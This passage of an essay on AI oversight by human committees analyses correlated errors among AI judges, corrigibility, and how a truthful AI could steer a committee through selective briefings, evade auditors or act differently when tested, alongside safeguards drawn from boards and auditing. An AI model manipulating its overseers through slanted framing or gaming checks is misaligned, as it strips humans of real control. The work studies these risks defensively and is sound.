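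*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar models are after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time, for example, will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. The measure is zero for models that agree only as much as independent ones would, and one for models that agree completely. Across 130 models, it rose with capability, even between models from different developers. The paper warns that people may come to rely on AI overseers just as the overseers' mistakes become more alike. The trend is a correlation on multiple-choice tests, and the paper doesn't establish its cause.

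The same study is relevant to having a second AI check the first one's briefing. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

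Later work measures how much a panel of AIs loses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicted fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

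9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

This number could not exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar models joined the panel. The best single model did about as well as the panel on this test and better on two others. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli counted as right whichever answer most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings that are less popular with humans. The models also date from 2024 and 2025. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a similar result with judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The median verdict of the three did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven tests. In 82 of 83 cases that another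 AI judge, Jev, had confidently got wrong, the three-model median was the same wrong answer.

A second AI still helps, even when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose two keyholders read briefings from different AIs, each of which misleads 5 percent of the time, and the correlation between the briefings' errors is 0.391, as in Kohli's test. Both briefings would mislead in about 2.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.25 percent if their errors were independent. Both keyholders would wrongly approve in about 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 5.0 percent if they shared one briefing and 2.0 percent if the errors were independent. The second AI therefore removes about three fifths of the extra risk from sharing a briefing.

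A correlation measured on sentence pairs is only a rough guide to briefings about an AI's safety. The correlation could be much higher if every AI worked from logs that the overseen system had selected, because even excellent analysts can't report a failure that those logs omit.

### What the extra keys still stop

Even when keyholders share a briefing, requiring three of them to approve instead of one cuts wrong approvals from 14 to 3.7 percent. Nearly all of that improvement comes from cases where the briefing was clear and somebody was careless. Wrong approvals despite a clear briefing fall from 9.5 percent of all cases with one keyholder to 0.1 percent with three.

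Keyholders may check less carefully when they know that others will check too. If this raised each person's chance of approving after a clear briefing from 0.1 to 0.2, three keyholders would still wrongly approve only 4.4 percent of the time. Complacency would do more damage if it also made them stop asking whether the briefing was misleading.

The protection against bribery and threats doesn't depend on the briefing, but it can also fail for all three keyholders at once. If they report to the same chief executive, that person may be able to pressure them all. Suppose this pressure works in 1 percent of decisions. The chance that all three give in is then at least 1 percent, far higher than the one in 125,000 calculated for an outsider who must corrupt them separately. Choosing keyholders with different employers would reduce this risk even if they all read the same briefing.

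Requiring several people's approval also makes it harder for an AI, or anyone else, to get its way by influencing one person in private. If Ana, Ben and Carla must all consent, an AI that has flattered Ana for six months still needs Ben's and Carla's consent.

Letting any one of the three pause the AI doesn't solve the problem of a shared briefing. It protects well against a keyholder who is corrupt or inattentive, since either of the others can still act. But nobody will pause the AI if all three think nothing is wrong. If each overlooks a danger with the same probabilities as in the approval example, this happens 3.7 percent of the time, as often as all three would have approved an unsafe expansion.

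## What deferring to a committee asks of an AI that informs it

A misleading briefing can lead three keyholders into the same mistake even if the AI that wrote it is ready to obey whatever they decide. This casts doubt on whether an AI can really defer to a committee that it also informs. The argument runs:

1. A corrigible AI carries out whatever the committee decides.
2. It must also tell the members what they need to know to decide.
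3. What it tells them changes how they vote.
4. A capable AI can foresee how each possible briefing would change the vote.
5. So by choosing a briefing, it partly chooses the decision that it then obeys.

### Testing the premises

The first premise follows from the usual meaning of corrigibility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates five conditions for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible AI shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from shutting it down, doesn't try to get itself shut down, makes sure that any AI it builds will also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

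These conditions are easier to apply to a shutdown button than to a committee's vote. Suppose the AI knows about a serious fault in its own work, and the committee will pause the AI if it reports the fault but not if it leaves the fault out. The AI then helps cause its own shutdown by reporting the fault, or helps prevent one by omitting it. Because anything the AI writes or omits may affect the vote, it can meet both the second and third conditions only if they concern what it is trying to achieve.

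The same example shows why the AI can't escape the second premise by keeping quiet, since silence about the fault would protect it from a pause. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (Potham and Harms, 2025; FMs are foundation models, or large general-purpose AI systems) lists "active transparency" alongside "unconditional deference" among the essential characteristics of a corrigible AI.

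The third premise is only sometimes true. Experiments on summaries, wording and written reasons have found effects ranging from none to large, and a small effect changes the result only when the vote is close.

As for the fourth, the AI doesn't have to predict votes perfectly. It may be enough to know that Carla worries about cost and that her vote will probably be decisive. The company could try to keep the AI from learning such things, but then the AI would write worse briefings, because it can't explain something clearly to Carla without some idea of what she already knows. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to a robot moving around a room, which can stay out of someone's way only by guessing where that person wants to go.

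It is harder to say whether foresight matters if the AI has no preference about the result. Of the two true briefings described earlier, one led to a 40 percent chance of expansion and the other to a 25 percent chance. An AI that tossed a coin to choose between them would foresee both results and favour neither. Each toss would still move the chance of expansion 7.5 points above or below its average of 32.5 percent, which is a bad way for a committee to reach decisions. But the errors would go in both directions, and the AI would not be pushing the committee towards either result. An AI that wanted expansion would pick the first briefing every time.

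So the conclusion is true in a weak sense of every adviser, including a human secretary, because the choice of briefing affects the decision. That choice threatens deference when the adviser makes it to get a particular decision. The threat is more serious when the available briefings differ more in their effect. If the chance of expansion is 40 percent after the most favourable true briefing and 25 percent after the least favourable, the decision still depends mostly on the members. If the chances are 95 and 5 percent, an AI with a preference almost always gets the decision it wants, and it gives up very little by obeying afterwards.

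### An AI that wants the committee to decide well

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, deferring is in the AI's interest. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes the basic version. An AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait for a human to either approve the action or switch the AI off. The AI wants what is good for the human but isn't sure whether the action would be good for them.

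Suppose the AI thinks expanding its permissions has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead without asking is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the committee were always right, waiting for its decision would be worth 6. If it were right 69 percent of the time, as in the earlier example of five members with a shared briefing, waiting would be worth 2.9, still more than going ahead.

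With equal stakes like these, an AI that thinks the action is probably good should wait as long as the committee is right at least as often as the AI is confident. At 60 percent confidence, it should wait for a committee that is right 69 percent of the time. At 95 percent, it should not. Agrawal and colleagues prove a similar result for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how erratic the human's choices are, the AI is willing to wait only when

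|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β.

For example, if σ is 4 and β is 2, the AI waits as long as the expected value is between −4 and 4. If it becomes more certain and σ falls to 2, that range shrinks to between −1 and 1.

An AI of this kind also has an incentive to inform the committee well. At 60 percent confidence, a briefing that raised the committee's accuracy from 69 to 80 percent would raise the value of waiting from 2.9 to 4.

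Informing matters even more when neither side has all the facts. Garber and colleagues studied this version of the game in 2025. In a small example, only the AI knows whether a software change has passed thorough tests, and only the committee knows whether the change will work with a system the company is about to buy. Each of these has an even chance of being true, independently of the other. A well-tested change is worth 3 if it works with the new system and −1 if it doesn't. A poorly tested change is worth −5 either way.

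| What the AI does | Average value per change |
|---|---|
| Always waits and says nothing | 0 |
| Releases well-tested changes without asking, and waits on the rest | 0.5 |
| Reports the test result and waits | 0.75 |

In the first case, the committee refuses everything, because even a compatible change is worth (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 on average. An AI that shared the company's aims but couldn't tell the committee anything would do better by going around it. Once the AI can report the test result, it does best by deferring.

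However, Nayebi reports Garber and colleagues' finding that giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to wait. The human draws inferences from the AI's decision to wait, and those inferences depend on what else the human knows.

All of this assumes that the AI wants what the committee wants. If it is wrongly certain that expansion is good, it has no reason to want a second opinion, and if something forces it to wait anyway, it will prefer whichever briefing wins the vote. The five members may also want different things. When an outage would harm one department and benefit the other two, the committee may have no single goal for the AI to share.

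### Taking away the motive

Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 that designers make an AI indifferent to whether people shut it down, and Soares and colleagues explored the idea in 2015. To apply this to the committee, suppose the AI's ordinary goal gives it 10 points if the committee expands its permissions, 4 if they stay the same and 0 if the committee pauses it. The designers add 0, 6 and 10 points respectively, so that every result is worth 10. The AI then gains nothing by biasing the briefing towards expansion.

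The AI has nothing to gain by writing a good briefing either, since a blank page earns the same 10 points with no effort. Harms similarly complains that an indifferent AI wouldn't repair a broken stop button or bring relevant information to anyone's attention. The designers would have to reward the quality of the briefing separately, but that reward could bring back a motive to slant it. If members rated briefings and gave higher marks to those they agreed with, the AI would learn to please whichever side had more members.

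*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more targeted approach. The AI can still care about the result, but it gets no credit for bringing it about through certain "delicate" parts of the world. In the paper's simplest example, a person is standing on the short path to a goal. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The proposed method scores the agent as if its actions could not change the person's position, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round. If the person is already off the path, the agent takes the short one.

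For the committee, the delicate part would be the members' beliefs. Suppose expansion is worth 10 to the AI, and two true briefings would give it chances of 40 and 25 percent, so that they would ordinarily be worth 4 and 2.5. If the designers fix the members' beliefs for scoring purposes at a level that gives expansion a 30 percent chance, both briefings are worth 3. Unlike an indifferent AI, this one still has a reason to prepare for an expansion that looks likely.

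But a briefing is supposed to influence the committee by changing its members' beliefs. An AI that gets no credit for changing beliefs also gets none for correcting mistakes, so the designers again need a separate reward for informing members well. They also have to decide which beliefs to use for scoring. The beliefs members would have if the AI told them nothing are a poor choice, because nobody wants the committee to vote in ignorance. The beliefs they would have after a standard briefing would be better, but somebody has to write that briefing, and no briefing is neutral.

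Removing an AI's motive to influence the committee also doesn't remove its influence. An AI that habitually puts costs before benefits would keep doing so under either proposal. An agent that isn't trying to push anyone may still do it by accident, as happened in a variant of the river example where the agent sometimes moved at random.

### Ranking deference above truthfulness

Nayebi gives the AI five separate goals. In order of priority, they are waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding actions that close off future options, and being useful at its ordinary task. The AI adds up its scores on all five, weighted so that sacrificing waiting or truthfulness for a lower-priority goal never raises the total.

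For example, if usefulness can range from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions in a simple case. One false sentence changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, so the AI loses 8 points. It could gain at most 5 points on the two lower goals, so it won't lie.

Truthfulness, as Nayebi defines it, requires only that every sentence be true. The briefing that opens with the nine-day delay meets this requirement, as do the one that opens with the four hundred prompt repairs and a blank page. The AI's first goal doesn't distinguish between them either, because the AI waits for approval in every case. Unless the designers make the fourth goal cover what members believe, the AI will choose between briefings based on usefulness, the goal with the lowest priority in the scheme. If usefulness means releasing software quickly, the AI can write whatever true briefing is most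 likely to win it more permissions.

Nayebi says truthfulness removes the AI's incentive to talk people into shutting it down for false reasons. A truthful AI could still talk them into or out of a shutdown by giving reasons that are true but unrepresentative.

Nayebi also proves that corrigibility alone doesn't ensure that people benefit, but that this scheme gives them an average benefit of at least zero, provided that doing nothing isn't harmful on average and the overseer switches the AI off whenever the action looks worse than doing nothing. This is a low bar, since the committee member who approved expansions after a one-day trial met the condition for overseers and ended up exactly as well off as if she had refused every time. The result is useful for ruling out disobedience and lies, but it doesn't show that the committee gets the evidence it would have chosen.

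### Making correction the only goal

Harms thinks it is a mistake to add deference to an AI whose main goal is something else. He proposes that the AI's only goal be to give the people it answers to the power to find and fix its flaws. Such an AI would have the same reason to inform the committee as to obey it, since members can't correct a fault they don't know about. It would also have no competing goal, such as keeping a release on schedule, that could affect what it showed the committee first.

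This is probably the most direct answer to the argument, because it gives a motive for briefing people well that doesn't depend on how they vote. Harms also treats true but slanted briefings as a serious concern. He counts it as manipulation to use true statements to redirect people's attention so that they are less able to think about something they would otherwise have considered.

He explains power with the example of a queen ordering dinner. Her servants give her more power the more reliably they bring what she orders. But if they read her face and bring her favourite dish no matter what she orders, she has no power over dinner, even though she eats well. A committee would be in the same position if its AI worked out what the members really wanted and wrote whatever briefing would get them to vote for it.

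It is difficult to separate help from manipulation. Harms tried a formula that penalised the AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if it had done nothing. He acknowledged that this would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy with someone. If Eve began to care more about customers' privacy after reading an honest account of a data leak, the AI would be penalised for that too. Harms later found a worse problem in his measure of power, which was that an AI maximising it could score well by creating a world that almost everyone would consider terrible. He now recommends the mathematics only as a cautionary tale.

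He still thinks the goal is right and that examples could teach it better than a formula. But in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025, he noted that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice. Without such tests, it is hard to know whether an AI trained this way would treat the committee differently from one trained to be generally helpful.

### Aiming for the vote that informed members would cast

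Another approach is to judge the briefing by the decision it leads to. The AI would try to bring the committee to the decision its members would make if they knew everything relevant.

Armstrong (2018) explains in *The limits of corrigibility* why something like this seems necessary. He imagines an old billionaire who wants to look through the family photographs before dividing his money among his grandnephews. There are too many albums to get through, so his valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. The valet should obviously bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to judge the grandnephews on. But it is less clear which photographs are representative if the billionaire says he cares only about kindness and the valet knows he also likes flattery. The valet's task is harder still if the billionaire wants to leave the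 money to charity and has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good. The valet could then shape the billionaire's values as well as his decision.

Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden techniques won't solve this, because a capable AI could bring about the same result by pleasant and permitted means. He concludes that corrigibility has to be defined by comparing what people end up doing or believing with some idealised version of it. That requires knowing a great deal about human values, and an AI that knew enough would hardly need to be corrigible.

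Suppose an AI briefing its oversight committee thinks it 80 percent likely that fully informed members would approve an expansion. If its goal is for the committee to reach the decision they would make if fully informed, it should write whichever briefing is most likely to win approval, because it believes a refusal would probably be a mistake. The members then get a one-sided briefing that omits the AI's 20 percent doubt, which they ought to hear about. Including the doubt would improve their understanding but make the AI less likely to achieve its goal.

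Full information can also lead to a vote that members would rather avoid. The three department heads did worse on average when they knew where the outage would occur, because two of them always outvoted the third. If they had asked beforehand not to be told, an AI that aimed for the fully informed vote would have had to override that request.

The decision the committee would make if it were informed is more useful for checking a vote afterward than as a result for the AI to aim for. After a vote, the committee could ask the AI whether anything in the logs would have changed the outcome, and the AI could answer without having tried to produce a particular one.

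### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

In the discussion below Armstrong's essay, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, objected that corrigibility needn't be defined by techniques or results. He argued that people can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve, and if it says it is trying to get them to believe something, they can tell it to stop. If its answer doesn't reflect its aims, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency, unless it tells more and more lies to stay consistent, which would be a much more blatant failure.

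A committee could use this test at every meeting. Before the vote, Dan might ask why the nine-day delay comes first. If the AI put it there to make expansion more likely, a truthful answer would reveal that, and giving a false reason would be lying.

Armstrong replied that misleading people with truthful answers is easy. His valet could truthfully say that he was helping the billionaire write his will as best he could, as instructed. Similarly, the AI could tell Dan that it was trying to help the committee reach a sound decision.

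Wei Dai, another participant, raised a harder case, in which the AI has nothing to hide. It openly offers to go through the arguments on both sides, but unknowingly gives too much weight to one kind of argument, and presents the arguments so clearly that they become very convincing. The user can ask any number of questions, get honest answers and still be persuaded of something false. Christiano accepted that this could happen. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and doesn't expect it to free them from error. His test is therefore best at catching an AI that must lie to conceal a motive, and does little about a sincere bias.

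### Rules for the briefing

The committee could avoid some of these problems by deciding for itself what a briefing should look like. It might require the AI to put the record of failures before the expected savings, for example, and to give each side the same number of pages. The AI could then defer to the committee on the briefing as well as the decision. Rohin Shah suggested something similar for the valet, who would ideally list the ways he could persuade the billionaire and ask which of them the billionaire would endorse.

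The members will need a briefing on the briefing rules, and the AI may write that too. This is less of a problem than it seems, because a rule that applies to the next forty decisions is harder to slant than a single page about one of them. The AI may not know which side the rule will favor. Putting failures first helps the case for a pause this month, but it might help the case for expansion next month if the engineers turn out to have caused the failures.

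Rules also can't cover every case. If the committee asks for twelve figures and the AI knows of a thirteenth that would change three votes, reporting only the twelve would leave the members badly informed. But giving the AI discretion to add the thirteenth lets it choose which extra facts to bring to their attention. It seems better to allow the addition and require the AI to label it, so that members know the AI included it on its own judgement.

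A simpler rule would let the AI report facts but not make recommendations. This would remove the most visible kind of influence, but the AI could still influence the committee through its choice of facts. The rule may even make the AI's influence harder to allow for, because members can discount an open recommendation but can't tell from a table of figures which way its author leans. Bare recommendations can also be useful, as they were in the competition-screening study.

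A ban on recommendations could also suppress a warning. If the AI thinks that expanding its permissions would be dangerous, the committee needs to hear that plainly. One compromise would let the AI recommend restrictions on itself but not expansions. An AI that wanted more permissions would gain nothing by giving a false warning, so members could take its warnings more seriously than its endorsements. But members might start to treat the AI's silence as approval, and the AI could learn that they do, so they would have to remember that silence doesn't mean the AI approves.

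### Five people instead of one

Most of these proposals assume that the AI answers to one person. When it answers to five, it can easily follow a vote, but much of what the members ask of it never goes to a vote.

Ana may want a briefing that starts with the cost of delays, while Eve, another committee member, may want one that starts with failures. If the AI gives each of them what she asks for, it defers to both, but the members no longer share a common set of facts and the AI could tell them different things. If it sends everyone the same document, at least one member won't get the briefing she wanted, and all five may make the same mistake. It could send everyone both versions, but this works only if five busy people are willing to read twice as much.

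Private questions cause a sharper conflict. Suppose Carla asks the AI how Ben is likely to vote, and the AI can make a good guess because it has read his messages. Answering would give Carla an advantage over the others, because she could use the answer to decide whether to vote strategically. Sending the answer to all five members would be worse, because it would reveal Ben's likely vote before he had made up his mind. Refusing seems right, but then the AI is deciding what a member of the committee may know. If the committee agreed on a rule in advance, the AI could refuse on the committee's authority instead of its own.

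The order in which people speak can matter too. If one person tells an AI four times to pause and then tells it to carry on, it should carry on, because people are entitled to change their minds. An AI that treated a five-member committee the same way would obey whoever spoke last, even if the other four disagreed. Treating all the votes at a meeting as a single decision solves this for formal votes, but not for separate requests, such as when Carla asks on Monday for a section on audit costs and Dan asks on Tuesday for the AI to cut it. If the AI always followed the latest request, the member who wrote to it closest to the deadline would have the most power.

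Members may also disagree about who sets the rules. Suppose three of the five tell the AI to stop including Eve's objections in the briefing. Obeying would help silence the minority, but refusing would override a majority of the people the AI is supposed to defer to. In Harms's story about an AI with two masters, the AI refuses one master's order to stop answering to the other, because the other could never correct that mistake afterwards. Eve's case is milder, since she can still speak at the meeting. The AI could reasonably obey while telling all five members what it had left out and on whose instructions. A committee could avoid putting the AI in this position by requiring all five votes to change what any member may see or submit.

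The committee also changes over time, partly because of the AI. Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should answer to its users as they were at the start or as they are now. Christiano chose the current users. That seems right for a committee too, since the AI shouldn't ignore today's vote because last year's members would have voted differently. But after a year of briefings, the AI has helped form the opinions it defers to, and small biases that nobody noticed in the early briefings could shape what the members later ask for.

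Agrawal and colleagues study several AIs under a single human, the reverse of a committee with one AI. They find that AIs that would each wait for approval when acting alone may not wait when their actions interact. This problem doesn't arise if the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. A company that used one AI to write its software and another to brief the committee couldn't assume that the values would add up this way.

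### What developers have written down

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks it not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. It also rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, and treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. OpenAI's Model Spec says its models' behavior should be founded on faithfulness to human intent, subject to human oversight and to limits that OpenAI sets. It also lists honesty and human agency among its values.

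These rules would settle some of the five-member cases. An AI would break the rules if it hid its two worst failures from members who were inclined to side with it, or if it listed three outages to suggest a pattern it didn't believe in.

They help less when the AI is sincere. Suppose it puts the nine-day delay first because it thinks the members underestimate how serious delays are. It would be comfortable saying so, and it isn't trying to create a false impression. That opening could still sway the pivotal member, and the AI could be wrong about what the members underestimate. Faithfulness to human intent doesn't settle the matter either if Ana intends the briefing to show how serious delays are and Eve intends it to show what the engineers caught.

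## Ways to give the committee its own information and judgement

Rules for the AI don't help much when it follows them sincerely and is still wrong. The committee can also arrange for its members to learn some things from other sources and form some opinions before they hear from the AI. People who oversee other people have long faced this problem, with mixed results.

### Boards, ministers and the people who inform them

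Company directors can dismiss a chief executive who usually knows far more about the company than they do. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira model what such a chief executive will tell the board. Sharing information brings better advice, but it also makes the directors more likely to interfere. A chief executive who expects a tough board may therefore share less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier one. A corrigible AI accepts interference, so it would not have this reason to withhold information, but the managers who need its next release might have it.

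Ministers depend on officials much as the committee depends on the AI it oversees. In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber compared the minister to a dilettante facing an expert, and thought officials protected their advantage by keeping secrets. He wanted parliament to have the right to hold inquiries and question officials directly, so that it could learn facts the ministry hadn't chosen to offer.

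The American economist William Niskanen showed in 1971 how much politicians can lose when they don't know what a service costs. Suppose they value *Q* inspections at 10*Q* − *Q*², and each inspection costs 2. Four inspections would serve them best, with a value of 24 for a cost of 8. An agency that wants the largest possible budget can instead offer eight inspections for 16, take it or leave it. Eight are worth exactly 16 to the politicians, so they are just willing to accept but gain nothing. To get four, they would need to know the cost of an inspection and have the right to amend the offer.

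OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the company concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. Whoever was right, the board had published very little evidence that could have persuaded the staff. A committee that pauses an AI may also have to convince other people, which will be difficult if the only detailed account of the AI's work comes from the AI.

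A company can also leave its board out of a decision. Schuett and colleagues describe how Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned.

### Who hires the inspector

The best evidence on how to make inspectors more independent comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported.

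*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants to come under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

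Under the old rules, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a plant was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

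The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could accept higher pay and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Checks alone might not be enough if a reputation for leniency still brought the auditor customers.

### What carries over to an AI

An AI may suggest which engineers to hire to inspect it, which tests they should run and which records they should read. The committee can make those choices itself. The committee may also need money from outside the company, since a company that profits from the AI has its own reasons to prefer a lenient auditor.

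Unannounced checks matter too. The operators of the Gujarat plants knew when their auditors were coming, so they could turn on their pollution controls for the day. An AI that recognises a test could similarly behave better than usual, so the committee has reason to examine its ordinary work as well as its test results.

The main difference is that the Gujarat auditors filed false numbers. An AI that influences the committee without deception would pass every such check, because its numbers are true. To detect a slanted selection, someone has to look at the facts the AI left out. Smoke from a chimney is also easier to measure than an AI's readiness to release software without approval, so the committee's inspectors may have no agreed measurement to compare with the AI's.

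### Seven safeguards compared

The committee has several ways to get its own information and protect its own judgement, and each deals with a different kind of influence.

| Safeguard | Influence it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent staff and data | Choice of facts and tests | Money and wider access to sensitive records |
| Recording a judgement before the briefing | Framing and deference | Members' time |
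| Rights to add options and reorder votes | Agenda power | Longer meetings |
| One briefing and a log of private exchanges | Telling members different things | Shared mistakes and fewer frank questions |
| Competing advisers or a debate | One-sided arguments | More reading, and equal time for a bad case |
| An assigned dissenter | Agreement without scrutiny | Friction between members |
| Excluding the AI from decisions about itself | Its stake in the result | Loss of what it knows |

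### Independent staff and data

The committee's staff can show members what a briefing leaves out. For example, the briefing that opened with the nine-day delay in repairing a security hole left out the four hundred prompt repairs. If the staff picked 20 of all 401 repairs at random, there would be a 95 percent chance that all 20 were prompt. Members who saw this sample next to the AI's opening would realise that the delay was unusual.

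The staff would need direct access to the logs, because a random sample of records that the AI had already selected would have the same slant as the selection. They would also need an adequate budget, as the cost of the Gujarat audits shows. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This would give members information that doesn't pass through the AI, provided employees know they can go to the board and trust it.

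The staff will probably use another AI for some of their checking, and the AI under review might influence it too. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a blogger's experiment with 150 cases in which one AI defended a decision that its evidence didn't quite support and another AI audited the decision. When the first AI couldn't reply to the audit, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. When it could reply, it talked the auditor out of an objection in 12 percent of cases without offering new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent reduced this to 4 percent.

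These samples are small. An auditor that wrongly approved 12 percent of decisions, with or without a reply, would still get 25 in a row right about 4 percent of the time. But the failures that remained after the reminder tended to occur when the first AI could read the auditor's full reasoning and knew exactly which objection to answer. Strange Loop Canon suggests that an auditor should drop an objection only after receiving evidence that answers it or explaining why it no longer matters. Human staff could follow the same rule, although it might sometimes stop them from accepting a good argument based on facts they already knew.

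### Judging before reading

Each member could write down a provisional vote and a reason for it before opening the briefing. Suppose the first votes are 4–1 against expanding the AI's permissions and the final vote is 3–2 in favour. The committee can then ask the two members who changed their minds what persuaded them, and whether anyone has checked it.

The records become more useful over time. If members were equally likely to move towards expansion or away from it after each briefing, they would move towards it after at least 30 of 40 briefings only about one time in a thousand. A run like that would be a good reason to examine the briefings, though it wouldn't prove that they were slanted, since the facts may have favoured expansion.

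Writing down an opinion doesn't make people stick to it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after hearing from AI. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned to it. When people had been right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49 percent were still right at the end. Everyone recorded a first opinion, so the study can't show whether doing so helped.

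Members might also do their own research, and it could matter whether they do it before or after seeing the AI's answer. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to hard questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and then researched them online. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received questions written by GPT-4 to guide their checking, but the questions brought no overall improvement. The experiment didn't include people who did their research before seeing the AI's answer, as a careful committee would probably want its members to do.

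An AI could also help members think without offering an opinion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 people discuss American policies in groups of three. Some first spent seven minutes with a chatbot that only asked questions, such as what they knew and what they were assuming. Their groups then had better discussions than groups whose members had written down their thoughts on their own or watched an unrelated video, according to an AI that scored the transcripts on qualities such as reasoning and respect.

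However, the people who used the chatbot changed their opinions while talking to it, whereas the others changed theirs during the group discussion. If the overseen AI asked the questions, it could influence the judgement that members were supposed to form without it. Members should record their first opinion before talking to any AI. That opinion may be poorly informed, but the record will let them see later what changed.

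### Adding options and reordering votes

To weaken the AI's power over the agenda, the committee could let any member add an option up to a deadline and then draw lots for the order of the votes. On Ana's committee, where the majority preferences form a cycle, an AI that chose the order could make expansion win every time. With a lottery, expansion would win a third of the time. The lottery prevents anyone from using the order of the votes to get a particular decision, though it doesn't make the decisions wiser.

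The committee would learn more from a ranked ballot. Each member ranks all the options, and a secretary works out which option would win each possible two-way vote. With five options there are ten such votes, but each member fills in only one ballot. If one option beats all the others, the committee can adopt it. If the preferences form a circle, members at least learn that the order of the votes would decide the result. As with a straw vote, the AI shouldn't see the rankings while it can still change the agenda.

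These rights are of little use to members who can't think of a better option or don't have time to draft one. Independent staff could help by preparing at least one option that the AI hasn't suggested. But more options mean longer meetings, and a member who wanted to prevent a decision could propose a dozen. Requiring two members to support each addition would limit this, although it would make it harder to get an unusual idea on the agenda.

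### One briefing and a log of private questions

A common briefing and a log of private exchanges with the AI would let members compare what it has told each of them, which is enough to defeat a scheme that relies on telling members different things in private. The log only works if somebody reads it, and its usefulness depends on which exchanges they read.

Suppose the AI gives Ana and Ben conflicting impressions of the same proposal in private. A secretary who reads a random fifth of all private exchanges has a 4 percent chance of seeing both exchanges. If the secretary instead picks a random fifth of decisions and reads every private exchange about them, the chance rises to 20 percent for about the same amount of reading.

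Members may ask fewer questions if their colleagues can see what they ask. The secretary could circulate the AI's answers without saying who asked, but on a committee of five the others may guess. A common briefing also exposes everyone to the same mistake, which is how three keyholders failed together. The committee can reduce this risk by giving each member a different outside source in addition to the AI's briefing. Dan could talk to the engineers, for example, while Carla reads the staff's sample of repairs. They would then tell the others what they found.

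### Several AI advisers

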